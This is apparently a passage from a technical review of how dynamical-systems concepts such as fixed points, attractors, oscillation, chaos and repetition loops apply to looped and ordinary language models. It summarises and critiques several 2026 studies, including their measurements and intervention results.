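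Ouro and Huginn differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish that instability causes the decline. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained several versions of a small Parcae model in which a single number ρ replaced the matrix A. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes, while with ρ = 0.25, the state, predictions and attention behaviour remained steady. This is good evidence that stability matters, since little else differed between the versions.

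Instability can also ruin training. Prairie and colleagues found that failed runs of an earlier design had learned an A with an eigenvalue of size one or more. Their own design makes A diagonal, with diagonal entries between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while the earlier design succeeded at only one, or two with extra rescaling. Running more passes than were used in training helped little, as one would expect if the state had nearly stopped changing.

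A stable resting state isn't necessarily useful, as the spurious fixed points in Sudoku models showed. In Yang and colleagues' addition experiments, one arrangement of the rescaling steps kept the state bounded and led it to an attractor, but accuracy still collapsed. The retrofitted Llama, which settles to a fixed point, averaged 19.6% on the maths problems after eight passes, compared with 55.1% for Ouro, which doesn't settle. The two models were trained very differently, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of settling, but it shows that a model can reach a fixed point and still answer badly, or answer well without reaching one.

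### Using a fixed point to predict behaviour

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether looped language models should learn fixed points. Some use a small, fixed number of passes and ignore the question, while others train the model to settle at a fixed point and then run it for longer.

Huang and colleagues tested whether looped models with 1.6 billion weights had settled. While generating text, a looped model stores a record of each earlier token for every pass, and later tokens use these records. If the earlier tokens have reached fixed points, their records from the last pass should work for all passes. When training always used five passes, keeping only the last records cut accuracy on school maths problems from 50.6% to 21.2%. A model trained with varying numbers of passes, drawn from a learned distribution,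 still scored 47.9% with only the last records.

This test is stronger than watching the state slow down, because it replaces the state's path with its endpoint and checks whether the model still works. The result also depends on how many passes training computes gradients through. Among models trained with exactly five passes, running for 64 passes raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25% when training computed gradients through all five, but by at most 2% when it used only the last two.

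Tokens in the same text settle after different numbers of passes, and Huang and colleagues found that this number had only a weak correlation (0.14) with a token's position. A later token can nearly settle before an earlier one that it draws on, and its apparent fixed point may then still shift. An analyst therefore has to check the whole text, not just the token of interest.

They also changed input injection. At each pass, they remove the part of the old state that points along the input, because it can strengthen or cancel the new copy of the input. This lowered perplexity by 0.3% to 1.4% compared with Parcae's method.

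Looped language models, which repeat layers, usually perform somewhat worse than ordinary ones. At the largest size Huang and colleagues tested, a looped model with five passes had 6.3% higher perplexity than an ordinary model using about the same computation, but the ordinary model had three times as many weights outside its token embeddings. Prairie and colleagues found that looped models performed better when both the number of weights and the training computation were fixed. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that ordinary models did better in most recent comparisons at equal computation.

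### Why ordinary transformers have no single vector field

In an ordinary transformer, layer ℓ updates the state by

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + fℓ(x(ℓ)),

where fℓ has its own weights. A state that one layer leaves unchanged may be moved by the next, so there is a different set of arrows at every layer. There are also too few layers, from six to about a hundred, for the state's long-run behaviour to have a clear meaning.

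Different states can move closer together as they pass through a model's layers even when the layers share no fixed point, so clustering alone doesn't show that one exists. Suppose layer ℓ computes x/2 + ℓ. Starting states of 0 and 8 become 1 and 5 after the first layer, 2.5 and 4.5 after the second, and 4.25 and 5.25 after the third. The gap halves at each layer, but both states keep changing.

A language model applies the same rule each time it generates a token, then adds that token to the text and uses the longer text as its next input. The full state is the whole text, which grows at every step and so can never return to an earlier value. Random sampling also adds noise, unless the model always picks the most likely token. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) conclude in *Chaos in reason* that the hidden state of the latest token isn't enough to describe the system, because the next step also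 depends on earlier tokens.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the vocabulary of dynamical systems to ordinary language models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review by Maor Farid, marks each use as proved, measured or conjectured. These are some of its entries:

| Concept | Across layers | Across generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Tokens' states merge into a cluster (proved) | The model repeats one token (measured) |
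| Basin of attraction | Zones of high sensitivity separate classes of input (measured) | Some prompts lead to repetition and others don't (conjectured) |
| Saddle or ghost | No study found | No study found |
| Periodic cycle | No study found | The model repeats a phrase (measured) |

The results described here as proved apply to mathematical models, which may be much simpler than a real transformer. For example, the proof that tokens cluster uses a simplified form of attention. Farid tested the clustering prediction on GPT-2 with a score that is 1 when all tokens' states point the same way. With random weights, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the trained layers didn't gradually pull the tokens together.

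The lack of any study of saddles is a serious gap, because saddles explained how the three-bit memory network switched between memories. Nobody has an equivalent account for an ordinary language model.

### Concept attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) propose that a transformer's layers pull prompts about the same concept toward a common attractor. In Llama 3.1 8B, questions about *The Lord of the Rings* had similar states at layer 24 even when they shared few words, and formed a cluster separate from questions about *Star Wars*. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19.

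Chytas and Singh infer each "attractor" from clustering and calculate it by averaging the states of many prompts at the chosen layer. They then look for a simple contracting map that, applied repeatedly, carries the prompts' initial states to roughly where the model puts them. They compute a fixed point only for this map, which approximates the model but isn't the update of any of its layers. The map has a fixed point because they require it to contract.

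Their interventions do show that the averages are useful:

- To make the model withhold facts about certain fictional authors, they blocked any answer whose state was too similar to a stored average. On the hardest version of this test, overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.7% to 19.5%, and general usefulness slipped only from 62.7% to 61.3%.
- Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7 in Llama 2 7B. Similarity to the reference texts also fell, from 73.2 to 61.3.
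- Adding the average for one programming language made the model translate code into it without instructions.
- In models that describe pictures, adding back the state from the first generated token at every later step reduced invented details.

These results don't require attractors. If a direction in the state space represents toxicity, subtracting it can make text less toxic whether or not nearby states return to a resting point. The interventions are also slight evidence against attractors, because they are repeated. Chytas and Singh subtract the toxicity average at every token and keep adding the picture state throughout the description, whereas in the three-bit memory one sufficiently strong pulse moves the state into a new basin, where it stays.

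A more direct test would be to push the state off a cluster at one layer and check whether the following layers bring it back. Jaca and colleagues applied random pushes to the state in a 1.5-billion-weight model, though not around concept clusters. The disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle ones and shrank in the last few. Farid found that training made each layer of the Pythia models stretch disturbances more. Neither study tested Llama, but both make it doubtful that transformer layers generally act as contractions.

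### Oscillation during reasoning

Anderson (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Thought* that the state zigzags during reasoning rather than flowing smoothly toward attractors. Across more than 25,000 chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, Anderson recorded how the final layer's state changed from each token to the next, then measured the cosine similarity between successive changes. A value of 1 means that the state moves in a straight line, and −1 means that each step reverses the direction of the previous one. The average was about −0.4 for law, science, code and maths, in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

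A negative value like this doesn't require oscillation. The state that ends one step also starts the next. If every state were drawn independently around the same average in a space with many dimensions, this shared state alone would give −0.5.

A small change to that example gives exactly the reported value. If each state's deviation from the average is 0.2 times the previous deviation plus fresh noise, the expected similarity between successive steps is −(1 − 0.2)/2 = −0.4. Without the noise, this system has a stable fixed point, which the state approaches from one side because the eigenvalue, 0.2, is positive. The measurement therefore can't rule out an attractor.

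Anderson suggests that attention and the feedforward parts of each layer pull the state in opposite directions. But the data are comparisons of the final layer's state from token to token, so they don't show what happens inside a layer. Anderson also didn't compute a fixed point.

### Chaos in chains of thought

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos by slightly changing the numbers that represent a prompt. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the original and changed versions, always choosing the most likely token to avoid sampling noise. In about 90% of cases, both runs first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged.

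Chaos would make the distance grow exponentially on average, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Here the distance grew in jumps, an exponential curve usually fitted it poorly, and Jaca and colleagues couldn't obtain a reliable exponent. They present their results, along with plots of recurring states that resemble those of known chaotic systems, as evidence that chaos is possible.

Two texts can also diverge without chaos. If the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and every later token then depends on a different text. Similarly, in the non-chaotic system dx/dt = x − x³, trajectories that start on either side of the separatrix end far apart.

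An experiment that limited how far back each token could attend gives a clearer result about the mechanism. When each token could attend only to itself, the change in the prompt never affected the output. With a medium-sized window, the prompt left the window before any token changed, and the runs stayed identical. With a large window, the runs diverged again after a delay. Attention therefore carries the disturbance forward, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model has attractors or where their boundaries lie.

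### Repetition loops

The best evidence for an attractor in an ordinary language model is its tendency to repeat a word or phrase indefinitely. The full text keeps growing, so the repetition counts as an attractor only if the analyst considers just the most recent tokens. The repetition is directly visible in the output, unlike a cluster of hidden states.

Farid describes escape from a loop as a ball leaving a valley under random shaking. Suppose that the repeated token's score exceeds its only competitor's by Δ. At sampling temperature T, which sets how random the choice is, the probability of leaving the loop is

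1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)).

With Δ = 2, this is about 12% at T = 1 and 1.8% at T = 0.5. In twelve GPT-2 loops, the effect of temperature matched the score gap to within 5% to 12%. This agreement is a fairly weak test, because it follows largely from the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

The change in the gap is more informative. The gap widens as a loop continues, because each repetition makes another more likely, and then levels off. Farid tried raising the temperature when a loop began, deleting the text back to the start of the loop, and adjusting the temperature continuously. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.
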